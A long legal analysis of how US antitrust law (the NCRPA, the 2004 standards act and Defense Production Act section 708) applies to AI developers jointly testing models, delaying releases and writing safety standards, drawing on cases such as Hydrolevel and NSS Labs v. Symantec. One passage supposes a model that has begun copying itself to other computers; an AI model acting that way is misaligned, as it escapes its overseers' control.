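In 1993 Congress also told courts to consider worldwide capacity, where appropriate, when they define the market. This usually favors the defendants, because including foreign suppliers reduces the venture's market share. American AI developers could point to Chinese laboratories as competitors. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the online law and policy forum Just Security, describes those laboratories as only months behind the American developers. But a judge might not count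 a Chinese model as a real alternative for some American customers, such as hospitals.

The rules on legal fees also apply automatically. In an ordinary antitrust case, a winning defendant usually has to pay its own lawyers. Under the NCRPA, it can recover its costs if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". Few claims meet that standard. The rule might discourage someone from suing over a testing program merely to force a settlement, but a plaintiff with a respectable theory runs little risk of having to pay the defendant's costs.

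The word "contract" in the rule-of-reason clause could matter a good deal for AI safety work. Congress defined a joint venture broadly, as any "group of activities" with certain purposes, but the clause protects only a person "making or performing a contract" to carry out such a venture. Felstead points out that this may leave out cooperation without a contract. If two researchers at rival companies compare notes by telephone, their employers may not be able to rely on the clause.

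### How detrebling works

The protection that does require a notice is detrebling. Against a venture that has filed, a winning plaintiff recovers its loss once, with interest, instead of three times over. If *D* is the loss, *I* the interest and *C* the cost of the suit including a reasonable attorney's fee, the two awards are:

- ordinary case: 3*D* + *C*
- venture with an effective notice: *D* + *I* + *C*

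The interest runs from the earliest date on which the plaintiff can prove an injury until the day of judgment, unless the court finds that unjust. The rate is the one federal courts apply to unpaid judgments, which follows Treasury yields. Suppose a court finds that a joint testing program broke the law and cost customers $200 million, and that the judgment comes five years after the injury. At 4 percent interest, the members would owe about $243 million plus costs, compared with $600 million plus costs if they had never filed.

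The limit covers private suits, suits by state attorneys general on behalf of residents, and damages under similar state laws. It omits the separate provision under which the United States sues for three times its own losses, so federal agencies that buy AI services could apparently still claim the full amount. It also doesn't reduce criminal fines. Liability remains joint and several, so a plaintiff could collect the whole $243 million from one member.

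The limit is most useful for a first violation, because a defendant loses it if its conduct breaches an earlier court or agency order against the same kind of conduct in the venture.

### The notice and its deadlines

Any member can file for the whole venture by notifying the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at the same time, within 90 days after the members enter into a written agreement to form it. The notice gives the members' identities and the venture's "nature and objectives". The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* also requires a draft of the announcement the government will publish.

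The government then has 30 days to publish an announcement in the Federal Register that names the members and describes their planned activity "in general terms". The members can read the announcement beforehand and withdraw their notice if they object to it, but then they lose the protection from treble damages.

Publication can take much longer than 30 days. One group's update, filed in July 2025, wasn't published until January 2026. Congress allowed for such delays by having the protection start when the 30 days end, even if the announcement comes out later.

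Detrebling applies only to claims filed after the notice takes effect. Anyone who sues sooner can still seek treble damages. As the law is worded, the conduct may predate the notice if it falls within the notice's scope. A consortium could therefore start testing on the day its members signed the contract and file the notice two months later, risking treble damages only if someone sued in the meantime.

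The agencies don't approve the venture or make the findings that section 708 requires of the Attorney General, which are that the arrangement is necessary and that a less restrictive one would fail. In a later lawsuit, either side can use the agencies' handling of the notice only to show that the venture filed and the government published, not as evidence of whether the venture was lawful. The lack of an approval step makes the process quick, but it also leaves a consortium without an official opinion on whether its plans are legal.

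Everything in the file except the published announcement stays confidential and is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An AI consortium could announce that it studies dangerous capabilities in AI models without telling the public which safeguards its testers had defeated. Being vague with the agencies would be a mistake, though, because detrebling covers only conduct "within the scope" of the notice. According to the Antitrust Division's manual, in the Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, the protection depends on an adequate notice. A consortium would therefore be sensible to put the detail into the confidential filing and keep the public description short.

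A venture must report a change in its membership to both agencies within 90 days to keep the limit on damages. This condition applies to the venture as a whole, so if the secretariat forgets to report one new member, a plaintiff might argue that every member has lost the limit. The department also expects an update when the venture changes its activities or objectives.

### Extra conditions for production

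Production ventures must meet two more conditions to get detrebling. Their principal production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Each member, and every company that controls one, must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in production ventures at least as well as its own nationals. Congress wanted the 1993 extension to strengthen American industry, and it did not want to lower the risk of damages for factories abroad or for partners from countries that shut Americans out.

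A consortium that only tests its members' models and studies the results would not have to meet these conditions, because they apply only to production. They would become relevant if the members jointly built a model, perhaps one that attacks other models to find their weaknesses, and offered it to outsiders as a service. The consortium would then need to run the model mainly from American data centers and check who owns each member.

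### What counts as a joint venture

The act covers a venture only if it has at least one of the purposes Congress listed. These include "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts", developing or testing basic engineering techniques, and extending scientific findings into practical demonstrations. Such demonstrations include the experimental production and testing of models and prototypes. The list also covers production, testing connected with what the venture itself produces, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information".

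Congress then excluded eight kinds of conduct from the definition, even when they are part of a genuine research project.

| | Conduct outside the definition | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | The venture reasonably requires it |
| 2 | Restricting, requiring "or otherwise involving" a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product or service | Sharing out the venture's own product among members; licensing intellectual property it developed |
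| 3 | Restricting or requiring the sale or sharing of things developed outside the venture, or a member's other research | It is reasonably required to prevent misuse of members' proprietary information or of the venture's results |
| 4 | Dividing a market with a competitor | None |
| 5 | Exchanging information on production outside the venture | The venture reasonably requires it |
| 6 | Restricting, requiring or otherwise involving production outside the venture | None |
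| 7 | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | The production involves a new product or technology |
| 8 | Restricting or requiring a member's part in any other activity | The venture reasonably requires it, and exclusions 2, 3 and 6 do not apply |

Excluded conduct remains subject to ordinary antitrust law. A court may still find it legal under whichever test it would otherwise have used, but a plaintiff who wins can recover treble damages. A consortium that tests models and also fixes release dates would probably keep its protection for the testing, since Congress excluded individual activities from the definition of a joint venture, not the whole venture. A plaintiff would try to show that the testing and the fixing of release dates were parts of a single scheme.

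### Why joint testing probably qualifies

Suppose testers from several companies give an unreleased model a few hundred tasks to find out whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. This is "experimentation" in the ordinary sense, and also a systematic study of observable facts. A careful lawyer would rely on the wording about experimentation before the phrase about "testing of models," because Congress wrote that phrase in 1984 with physical models in mind and put it next to prototypes and equipment. The clause on testing connected with production would not help, because it covers only what the venture produces, and here each developer has built its own model.

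Felstead likewise thinks the NCRPA would probably cover work on shared methods for attacking models in tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. Sharing reports about safety incidents or methods of reducing risk should count as exchanging research information.

Exclusions 1 and 5 limit what the testers may tell one another. Testers may need to know how a model's safeguards work, and how it was trained if that affects what it can do. They rarely need its launch date or subscription price. If one company's testers pass such facts to their sales department, the NCRPA does not cover that exchange, even though it covers the testing. A consortium could make such exchanges less likely by having an outside laboratory do the testing and showing members only the findings about risk.

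### Why coordinated delay and a release veto probably do not

Offering an AI model to customers is the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a product or service. An agreement to postpone that offering restricts all three, so exclusion 2 applies almost word for word. The exclusion also covers a veto over a single member's release, because it applies to "any person who is a party" to the venture. Felstead reaches the same result for development pauses and thinks they may need an amendment to the law.

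The exception to exclusion 2 does little to help the members. Several of the other exclusions don't apply when the conduct is reasonably required for the venture, but Congress left that test out of exclusion 2. The members could therefore prove that a 60-day delay was essential to their safety research and still fall outside the definition. Exclusion 8 wouldn't help them either, because its allowance for restrictions that a venture reasonably requires doesn't extend to matters that exclusions 2, 3 and 6 already cover, including marketing.

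Members might promise one another not to release a model until the joint testers have finished with it, whatever the result. Even if nobody could veto a release and the wait lasted only two weeks, the promise would restrict when a member may sell its product, so the NCRPA would protect the tests but probably not the promise to wait for them. A member that decided on its own to wait would not have this problem.

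Withholding a certificate is easier to defend than blocking a release. A consortium that developed its own certification mark could refuse to license it for a model that had failed, since exclusion 2 exempts the licensing of intellectual property that the venture developed. The developer could still sell the model without the mark. If members agreed to sell only certified models, they would again be restricting one another's marketing.

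Exclusion 3 covers limits on a member's research outside the venture, including a pause in training. It has an exception for limits needed to prevent the misuse of proprietary information, such as keeping engineers from taking a partner's secrets into another project. The exception does not cover limits based on the risk that a new model will be dangerous. If a court regarded training as production, exclusion 6 would also apply, and it has no exception.

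In theory, the members could avoid some of these limits by building one frontier model together. Exclusion 6 doesn't cover the venture's own production, so they could agree how fast to develop the joint model. But they would also have to give up their separate models, or they would keep racing to develop those outside the agreement. Combining rivals' main products would harm competition far more than a short delay would, and a plaintiff would have ample grounds to challenge it under the rule of reason.

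Some people who want more cooperation on AI still support the line Congress drew between research and sales. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) asks the antitrust agencies to presume that AI research ventures help competition. One condition is that the participants remain free to compete independently once they have products to sell.

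### Who has filed, and why

American companies formed 575 research joint ventures from 1985 through 1994, or nearly 60 a year, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Most of them worked on industrial processes. The numbers later fell steeply. Link, Paton and Siegel (2001) studied this decline in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* and found that companies formed more ventures when American high-technology industries were doing badly against foreign competitors. The creation of the Advanced Technology Program, through which the Commerce Department helped pay for industrial research, also changed how readily companies joined.

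The decline came even though Congress had widened the legal protection in 1993. This suggests that a safe harbor makes cooperation less risky but doesn't give companies a reason to cooperate. AI developers would need their own reason, such as fear of a serious accident or the cost of testing alone.

Some companies may have joined research ventures to collude. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, the economist Michelle Sovinsky studied ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department became more lenient toward cartel members who confessed. This made collusion less attractive, because each member had more reason to betray the others, but it did not affect the benefits of research. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the change should not have affected their decisions. But Sovinsky found that the average probability of joining fell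 by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners.

This evidence is indirect and doesn't identify any venture that fixed prices. A statistical study can also only partly allow for other changes in these industries during the 1990s. But the results give antitrust officials a reason to ask what else rivals talk about when they meet to discuss research. The concern would be greater for an AI consortium with only a handful of members, all selling similar products.

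Rivals can also cooperate too little. Majewski, an economist in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, examined joint research contracts and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource the work. Congress had hoped that consortium members would learn from one another, but many consortia seemed to be organized to prevent this. An AI consortium might well do the same and send its models to an outside laboratory. This would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk, but members' engineers would learn less about how their rivals solve safety problems.

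Courts have said little about the NCRPA. *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, a law review article from the late 1990s, reported that no court had yet tested or applied it. In *Princo v. International Trade Commission* (2010), a patent dispute over recordable compact discs, a federal appeals court cited the rule-of-reason clause in support of the point that joint research is not illegal per se. The court did not have to decide how far the exclusions reach. The forecast for delays and vetoes therefore rests on the text of the law, which is unusually plain but which no judge has applied to anything like an AI release.

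### MLCommons, an AI group that files

MLCommons is an association of companies, universities and individual researchers that develops benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems. It is best known for measuring how fast computers can train and run AI models. In December 2024 it also released AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers.

The association filed its original notice on September 15, 2020, and the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) appeared two weeks later. The published notice lists 46 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and Nvidia. Several of these sell competing chips or AI services. The members described their planned work broadly, as research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning," publication of the results, and other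 activities the board might approve.

Five of the original members of MLCommons, including Alibaba and Inspur, gave addresses in China. Their membership did not require examining Chinese antitrust law, because MLCommons had formed a research venture and the act's nationality conditions apply only to production ventures.

MLCommons has had little paperwork to file since then. It reported membership changes in August 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, roughly as often as the 90-day rule requires for a group whose membership keeps changing. According to the Department of Justice's notice of March 2026, the January update added 18 members, 13 of them individuals, and removed two, with no change in the planned activity. The department took eight weeks to publish the update, but under the 30-day rule the delay did not reduce the members' protection.

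MLCommons measures systems and lets each company decide how to use the score, which makes it a good precedent for joint testing. It is a poor precedent for coordinated delay because it has never needed to decide when its members may sell their products.

The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious candidate to file, since its stated tasks include research and information sharing among the leading developers, but it does not appear to have filed, at least under its own name. Its members may think their current exchanges are too limited to need the protection, or they may not want to publish a description of them. MLCommons seems to be the closest thing to an AI safety body that uses the NCRPA.

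### Does fast, informal cooperation fit the NCRPA?

The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff-Banks bill, gives a different explanation for why AI developers make so little use of the law. It argues that safety researchers need to contact their counterparts at other companies quickly and flexibly. A researcher who finds a way around one model's safeguards, for example, may suspect that it works on other models too. The article says that formal contracts often don't suit this kind of work, so the notice procedure will generally be unavailable.

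They are right about the text. The 90 days run from a written agreement, and without one there is nothing to notify. Even the automatic protection of the rule of reason requires some kind of contract. A researcher who had to consult a lawyer before each conversation might reasonably decide not to have it.

But companies may not need a new contract for each conversation. MLCommons members joined a standing organization with a broad purpose, and its notice covers later work within that purpose. AI developers could likewise sign one agreement to exchange information about dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. They would file it once, and their researchers could start talking the same day. The government has 30 days to publish the notice, but the NCRPA doesn't require a venture to wait before it starts work.

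Some developers already sign such documents. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, although Felstead notes that very few details are public. If the members signed it around then, the 90 days for filing have passed, and they would probably need a new agreement to file under. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also requires members of its AI consortium to sign a research agreement with it.

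A standing agreement would work less well for companies that had not joined it. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and the smaller startups are outside the Frontier Model Forum. If one of them discovered an urgent problem, it could join that day and the venture could report the new member within 90 days. But a small company might not have a lawyer available to read the contract. The members would also have to foresee what their researchers might need to discuss. An agreement about biological weapons would not obviously cover a model that had begun to copy itself to other computers.

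Filing would not settle every lawyer's doubts either. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. A notice under the NCRPA could cover research on detection and limit the damages if that research led to an antitrust suit. But if the members then agreed to cut off the same customers, or to delay a new model's public release so that nobody could copy it, they would be restricting their own sales, and exclusion 2 would apply.

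## 2004: protection for standards organizations

Joint testing is of limited use unless AI developers agree on what counts as passing. In most American industries, private associations write such standards. Their antitrust risk became clear in 1982, when the U.S. Supreme Court held an association liable for its volunteers' misuse of a safety code in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*.

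The society, ASME, had more than 90,000 members and relied on volunteers from industry and government to write its codes. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers. It covered low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the flow of fuel to a boiler when its water drops low enough to risk an explosion. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a product that failed an ASME code was "at a great disadvantage in the marketplace".

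McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these cutoffs when Hydrolevel began selling a rival device with a time delay. The House Judiciary Committee's *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill that became the SDOAA, recounts what followed. McDonnell & Miller asked ASME how the code applied to time delays. The vice chairman of the responsible subcommittee worked for McDonnell & Miller, and he and the chairman approved the answer. The company's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code, and Hydrolevel was soon out of the market.

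McDonnell & Miller settled before trial, which left ASME as the only defendant, and a jury awarded Hydrolevel $3.3 million before trebling. ASME had neither authorized the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders would reasonably think they spoke for ASME. Justice Powell, dissenting, warned of the "potentially crippling burden of treble damages" on non-profit associations.

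An AI consortium could face the same problem. Suppose a startup's model relies on an unusual safeguard, and the committee member who decides whether it meets the standard works for a rival developer. If that member decides in the employer's interest, the consortium may be liable even if its board did not know.

### From *Hydrolevel* to the SDOAA

Congress took another 22 years to respond, and in the meantime it made private standards more important. A 1995 law required federal agencies to use them wherever practicable, and private standards replaced thousands of government ones. Plaintiffs could bring antitrust suits against the private bodies that wrote the replacements, although they generally could not bring such suits over government standards. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency asked the standards organization ASTM for new ways to inspect underground fuel tanks. Supporters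 of the existing method opposed the new standard for six years and then sued ASTM, which settled in 2002.

At the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on the bill in April 2003, James Shannon, president of the National Fire Protection Association, said that lawsuits usually arise when rivals carry their competition into a standards committee and the loser sues both the winner and the organization. Plaintiffs had sued his association several times and never won, but the defense was expensive. Shannon thought there was a good case for full immunity but asked only for the limited protection that research ventures already had. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) also notes that lawsuits over Rambus, a company accused of deceiving standards bodies about its patents, led organizations around the world to reconsider their own liability.

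The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, signed that June, extended the NCRPA to standards organizations. Courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and organizations that file a notice within 90 days of starting an activity are liable for only actual damages rather than triple damages. The same law toughened penalties for cartels by raising the maximum Sherman Act fine for a corporation from $10 million to $100 million.

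### The five attributes

To qualify under the SDOAA, an organization can be American or international, but its work must include planning, writing or coordinating voluntary consensus standards. Its procedures must have five attributes: openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The SDOAA defines these by reference to the 1998 revision of Circular A-119, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on private standards, but the circular defines only consensus. The middle column of the table explains the other four using the findings Congress placed at the start of the SDOAA.

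| Attribute | Requirement | What a body of a few AI developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Notice to everyone known to be affected, a chance to take part, and access to essential information | Publish drafts, and admit smaller developers, independent testers and customers |
| Balance of interests | No single group of interested persons dominates | Give people from outside the developers enough votes to affect the result |
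| Due process | A right to state a position and have it considered | Answer objections, including those from a developer whose model would fail |
| Appeals process | A right to appeal an adverse decision | Set up a panel free of the appellant's competitors |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not unanimity, after an attempt to resolve objections | Negotiate with dissenters before outvoting them |

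Openness is difficult in AI safety testing. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon contains questions and answers that nobody should publish. The consortium could publish the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the passing mark, and keep the questions secret. But a developer whose model failed might argue that the questions are "essential information", because it cannot dispute a test it has never seen.

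Balance would be even harder to achieve. Contreras reads the SDOAA as forbidding domination by one group, but not as requiring a seat for every interest or a fixed proportion of seats. Baron and Larouche (2019), in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, think an organization must also actively promote balanced representation. A committee made up only of leading developers would probably fail under either reading. Standards bodies have traditionally tried to balance producers against users, and all of the committee's members would be producers. That would weaken any argument that they are not a single group because they disagree about a great deal, including whether to let the public download their models.

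The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards organizations, has a stricter benchmark. Its traditional criteria allow no category of interest more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards, so four developers would need at least eight other members. ASTM requires only that producers not outnumber everyone else, so four developers would need at least four others. The SDOAA requires neither ratio, but a consortium that met ANSI's would have a good defense against a charge that developers dominated it.

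Seats don't guarantee influence, however. Contreras cites a 1978 study that found small expert groups, drawn largely from industry, did much of the detailed drafting at ASTM. The same could easily happen with AI, since the developers' engineers know the most about unreleased models.

Congress had seen an unbalanced standards process go badly. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Steel producers spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and directed them at the meeting by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988).

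Many technology companies avoid balanced organizations because these organizations are slow. Baron and Larouche describe how companies turned to consortia from the 1980s onward because small groups with similar preferences agree more easily. They think extending the SDOAA to bodies without the five attributes would invite abuse. A frontier AI consortium run by its founders would be much more like these consortia than like ASME. It could take its drafts to an accredited organization, but it would then lose control over the wording and probably the timetable.

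### Writing, interpreting and certifying

A qualifying organization has protection when it develops, issues, revises, interprets or maintains a voluntary consensus standard. ASME's liability in *Hydrolevel* arose from an interpretation. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed in a lawsuit over software testing, argued that an organization must also have used the required procedures for the activity in dispute. If courts agree, an interpretation that two committee officers made in private, as happened at ASME, might get no protection.

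The SDOAA also covers the use of a standard in "conformity assessment", the usual term for testing, inspecting or certifying something against a standard. For example, if a consortium had published a standard for how well AI models must resist requests to help with cyberattacks, the SDOAA would cover testing an unreleased model against it and granting or refusing a certificate.

The decision would have to rest on the standard, though. If testers found a danger the standard did not mention, the consortium could warn the developer, but it would have trouble defending a refusal as a use of the standard. It would first have to revise the standard through the same open procedure, and the developer might release the model before the revision was complete.

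The SDOAA covers only action "taken by a standards development organization," so an outside laboratory that ran the tests would have no clear protection of its own. Felstead asks whether the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme could serve as a standard-setting authority. It might qualify if it wrote its thresholds through an open and balanced process. But the duty to pause would come from the developers' contracts, and the SDOAA does not protect developers.

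Congress excluded three kinds of conduct:

- exchanges among competitors of information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standard or the assessment reasonably requires them;
- agreements that divide a market with a competitor;
- agreements that set or restrain prices.

For example, a certifier might need to know when a developer wants its result, but rival developers on the committee would not need to know the launch date.

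This list is much shorter than the one for research ventures. It lacks the general exclusion for marketing restrictions that puts coordinated delay outside the NCRPA's definition of a joint venture. It doesn't mention boycotts either, although Shannon had told the committee that the bill would never cover them. A consortium could try to argue that the SDOAA therefore covers a rule against releasing models that fail. The argument is weak, because the rule would still have to be part of developing the standard or using it in conformity assessment. An assessment ends when the organization grants or refuses the certificate, and a ban on selling the model goes beyond that.

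### Why the companies on the committee stay exposed

Congress justified the SDOAA partly by finding that standards organizations "do not stand to benefit from any antitrust violations" in their work. Companies on their committees may well benefit, as McDonnell & Miller did. The definition of a standards development organization therefore leaves out "the parties participating" in it. Another provision preserves treble damages against anyone who:

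1. takes part, directly or through an employee or agent, in standards work that a court finds illegal;
2. is not a full-time employee of the organization;
3. is in a line of business likely to benefit directly from that work, or is the employee or agent of someone who is.

An AI developer whose engineer votes on a safety standard would almost certainly meet all three conditions if the standard turned out to be illegal. A certificate would help the developer sell its models, and the standard might favor methods it already used. The developer could not use the SDOAA's rules on legal fees either. Congress specified that courts should judge participants by the same test as before, whatever test they apply to the organization, so a court could apply the rule of reason to the consortium and the per se rule to its members in the same lawsuit.

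Suppose four developers write a standard that keeps a rival out of the market, and a jury puts the rival's loss at $200 million. If the consortium had filed its notice, it would owe $200 million plus interest, while the developers would face the full $600 million. The plaintiff would go after the developers because they have far more money than the consortium's small secretariat, so detrebling would help the defendant the plaintiff has less reason to pursue.

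An independent expert, such as a university researcher with no commercial interest, does not meet the third condition, so the provision that preserves treble damages does not apply. But the limit on damages applies to claims against the organization, and the researcher is a participant, not the organization itself. Unpaid members of an AI standards committee would be wise to ask the consortium to cover their legal costs.

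The law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of the SDOAA's effectiveness because the act did not protect participants in standards organizations. Critics have a point, since an organization can't write standards if companies are afraid to send their engineers. But protecting every participant would also protect companies like the one that misused ASME's code. The case for protection is even weaker when the participants control the organization. Congress had in mind non-profit bodies with little stake in which competitor won, which hardly describes a consortium that four developers founded, funded and ran.

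Developers could lower their risk by doing some of the work as a research venture under the NCRPA, which does limit the damages a venture's members can owe. Experiments to find out which tests best predict misuse would fit in such a venture, but a vote on the passing score would be harder to present as research.

### The lawsuit over antivirus testing

Courts have said very little about the SDOAA. In *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, the law firm Schwabe saw little evidence that the act had limited liability as Congress intended. The case it discussed, *NSS Labs v. Symantec*, came close to testing the definition, and its facts are much like those of an AI consortium.

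The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) writes standards for testing security software. Most of its members sold this software, and a minority, including NSS Labs, tested it. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a standard that asked testers to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs objected that vendors could then tailor their products to the test. It sued AMTSO and several vendors, alleging that the vendors had agreed to boycott any tester who did not follow the standard.

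AMTSO replied that the SDOAA ruled out the per se claims against it. Two of the vendors, Symantec and ESET, asked the court to extend that protection to them as members, despite the wording of the definition. The Justice Department then intervened and argued that AMTSO might lack a balance of interests, because it had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. A requirement that, say, 70 percent of members approve a standard does little to ensure balance if one group holds most of the votes. The department also wanted courts to treat the SDOAA's protection from the per se rule as an affirmative defense, so that AMTSO would have to prove it qualified.

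AMTSO objected that this interpretation would gut the SDOAA. Baron and Larouche agree with the department that an organization must have the five attributes, but they see good reasons to make the plaintiff disprove them. The burden of proof matters because standards bodies had complained to Congress mainly about the cost of cases they eventually won. An AI consortium that had to prove its balance could rarely get a suit dismissed at the outset. It would first have to hand over records of who drafted what and how each member voted.

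The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left these questions open in August 2019. In its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the court noted that there might be factual issues about whether the SDOAA applied, but it dismissed the complaint because the standard was voluntary and had a plausible business justification, and because NSS Labs had not shown that the defendants had power in any market. The court allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint, but NSS Labs (2019) announced that December that it had dropped the case.

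AI developers who write the rules for testing their own models would be in much the same position as AMTSO's vendors. If the rules let the developers see the test questions in advance, independent testers could make the same complaint that NSS Labs made.

### When a standard stops being voluntary

The SDOAA protects work on voluntary consensus standards. The district court called AMTSO's standard voluntary because NSS Labs was free to ignore it and did so. By that measure, an AI safety standard is voluntary if developers can still release models that fail it. They might lose customers who insist on a certificate, but if each customer decides independently to require one, there is no agreement for a plaintiff to challenge.

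Such a standard can still count as private and voluntary after a government makes it compulsory. Most states gave ASME's boiler code the force of law, and the House Judiciary Committee still listed ASME among the bodies that write voluntary standards. If Congress required every frontier model to pass the consortium's test before release, developers could comply without any agreement among themselves, but they could still be liable for rigging the test. In *Allied Tube*, the steel producers argued that they were only trying to influence a code that governments routinely adopted, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense.

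Members who promised one another not to release a model that fails the standard would face section 1 of the Sherman Act without any help from the SDOAA, whatever protection the consortium itself could claim. Their promise would make the standard binding on them, even if it remained voluntary for outsiders. The Supreme Court remarked in *Allied Tube* that any agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute or purchase certain types of products". Courts usually accept this implicit restraint because standards can help buyers and companies are often free not to follow them. An explicit promise removes that freedom, so a court might well apply the per se rule.

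Certification can also turn into a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. The district court listed three signs of a per se illegal boycott: the boycott cuts the victim off from something it needs to compete, the companies behind it dominate the market, and they have no plausible argument that it makes the market more efficient or competitive. A plaintiff need not always prove all three.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers. If they agreed through the consortium to refuse computing power to anyone without a certificate, a startup might have no practical way to train or sell a model. The three companies would need to show that the refusal helped competition, and under *Professional Engineers* a general appeal to safety would not be enough. Each company could instead use the published test results to decide on its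 own which models to host.

Independent testers could be harmed too. According to NSS Labs' complaint, Symantec told AMTSO's members by email that it would not deal with testers who ignored the new standard, and other vendors made similar announcements at an AMTSO meeting two days later. The district court found no case where a court had applied the per se rule to conduct centered on standard setting, but it invited NSS Labs to describe a boycott that did not depend on the standard. An AI consortium would be safer if its members never used its meetings to discuss whom they planned to stop working with.

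## 2020 to 2026: section 708 agreements in practice

Research ventures and standards bodies can organize themselves and then claim their protection, but section 708 works only when officials choose to use it, and they seldom do. *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only two of the seven departments it reviewed used voluntary agreements between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The Transportation Department maintained two old agreements with the maritime industry, and Homeland Security, through FEMA, created a new one for the Covid-19 pandemic.

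### Seven months from first notice to first plan

FreightWaves' *FEMA launches 5-year supply chain plan for pandemic preparedness* recounts that in the spring of 2020, some governors complained of having to compete with one another, and even with FEMA, for scarce medical supplies. On March 27, President Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security authority to arrange voluntary agreements for the response to Covid-19. The secretary delegated this authority to the head of FEMA, who became the agreements' sponsor.

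| Date | Step | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2020 | FEMA announces a meeting to draft the agreement | 0 |
| May 21, 2020 | Public drafting meeting | 9 |
| June 5, 2020 | Public comments close | 24 |
| August 17, 2020 | FEMA publishes the agreement, with the Attorney General's finding | 97 |
| October 13, 2020 | First meeting to carry out the agreement | 154 |
| December 8, 2020 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action, on protective equipment | 210 |
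| May 24, 2021 | Four more plans: test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases | 377 |
| October 15, 2021 | Sixth plan, on transporting medical supplies | 521 |

FEMA officials told GAO that the Act's mandatory waiting periods were partly to blame for the delay, and in November 2024 the agency asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. But most of the delay would probably remain without the waiting periods, because the fixed waits for consulting the antitrust agencies and announcing a meeting add up to less than three weeks. FEMA had 34 comments to consider, according to its *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), and after comments closed it took ten weeks to produce a final text with the Attorney General's finding. The first plan, which needed its own finding, took another 16 weeks.

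An AI agreement that followed this timetable would come too late to address a danger that developers found two months before a planned release. Both the agreement and its plans would have to be in place beforehand. FEMA had an approved agreement in August 2020, but even during a pandemic it needed nine more months to finish the plan for test kits.

The protective equipment plan that FEMA (2020) published that December reserved some powers for "exigent circumstances", meaning a critical period in which the market probably could not meet the need and people would be seriously harmed without intervention. An AI plan could likewise authorize in advance a short delay that would begin only if a model failed a specified test. The Attorney General might hesitate to find, before anyone had seen the danger, that no milder measure would be enough. FEMA's plan addressed a similar problem by calling for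 the Justice Department to review each emergency measure wherever possible.

### Members and the information they shared

Companies could join only if FEMA invited them. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021), a January fact sheet, describes the members as a wide range of distributors, manufacturers, industry associations and others with relevant expertise. AdvaMed, a medical device trade group, had asked to join at the May meeting. According to MedTech Dive, FEMA replied that it would invite relevant organizations "at the appropriate time". FEMA, as sponsor, therefore chose the members, though the statute required them to be reasonably representative of the industry. Under the same arrangement, smaller AI developers would depend on the sponsor to invite them.

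The drug distributors' trade association, HDA (2020), commented that the draft agreement was broad in scope and suggested that companies agree to one step at a time. Under the final terms, a company signed the general agreement and then a separate one for each plan it joined. AI developers might find this structure attractive because a company could sign up for joint testing without joining a plan for coordinated delay.

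The fact sheet lists supply chains, manufacturing capacity and "pricing considerations" among the subjects that members could discuss. Lawyers normally tell competitors not to discuss pricing at all. FEMA limited the risk by acting as an intermediary. Under the first plan, companies sent commercially sensitive data to FEMA, which had to combine the figures and remove names as far as possible. It also needed approval from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before it showed anything to a competitor. Members could exchange such data directly only at FEMA's request, in urgent circumstances, when going through the agency was impractical or would endanger the plan. Reports to governors were to give figures by county where possible, and reports to the public could not break figures down below the state level.

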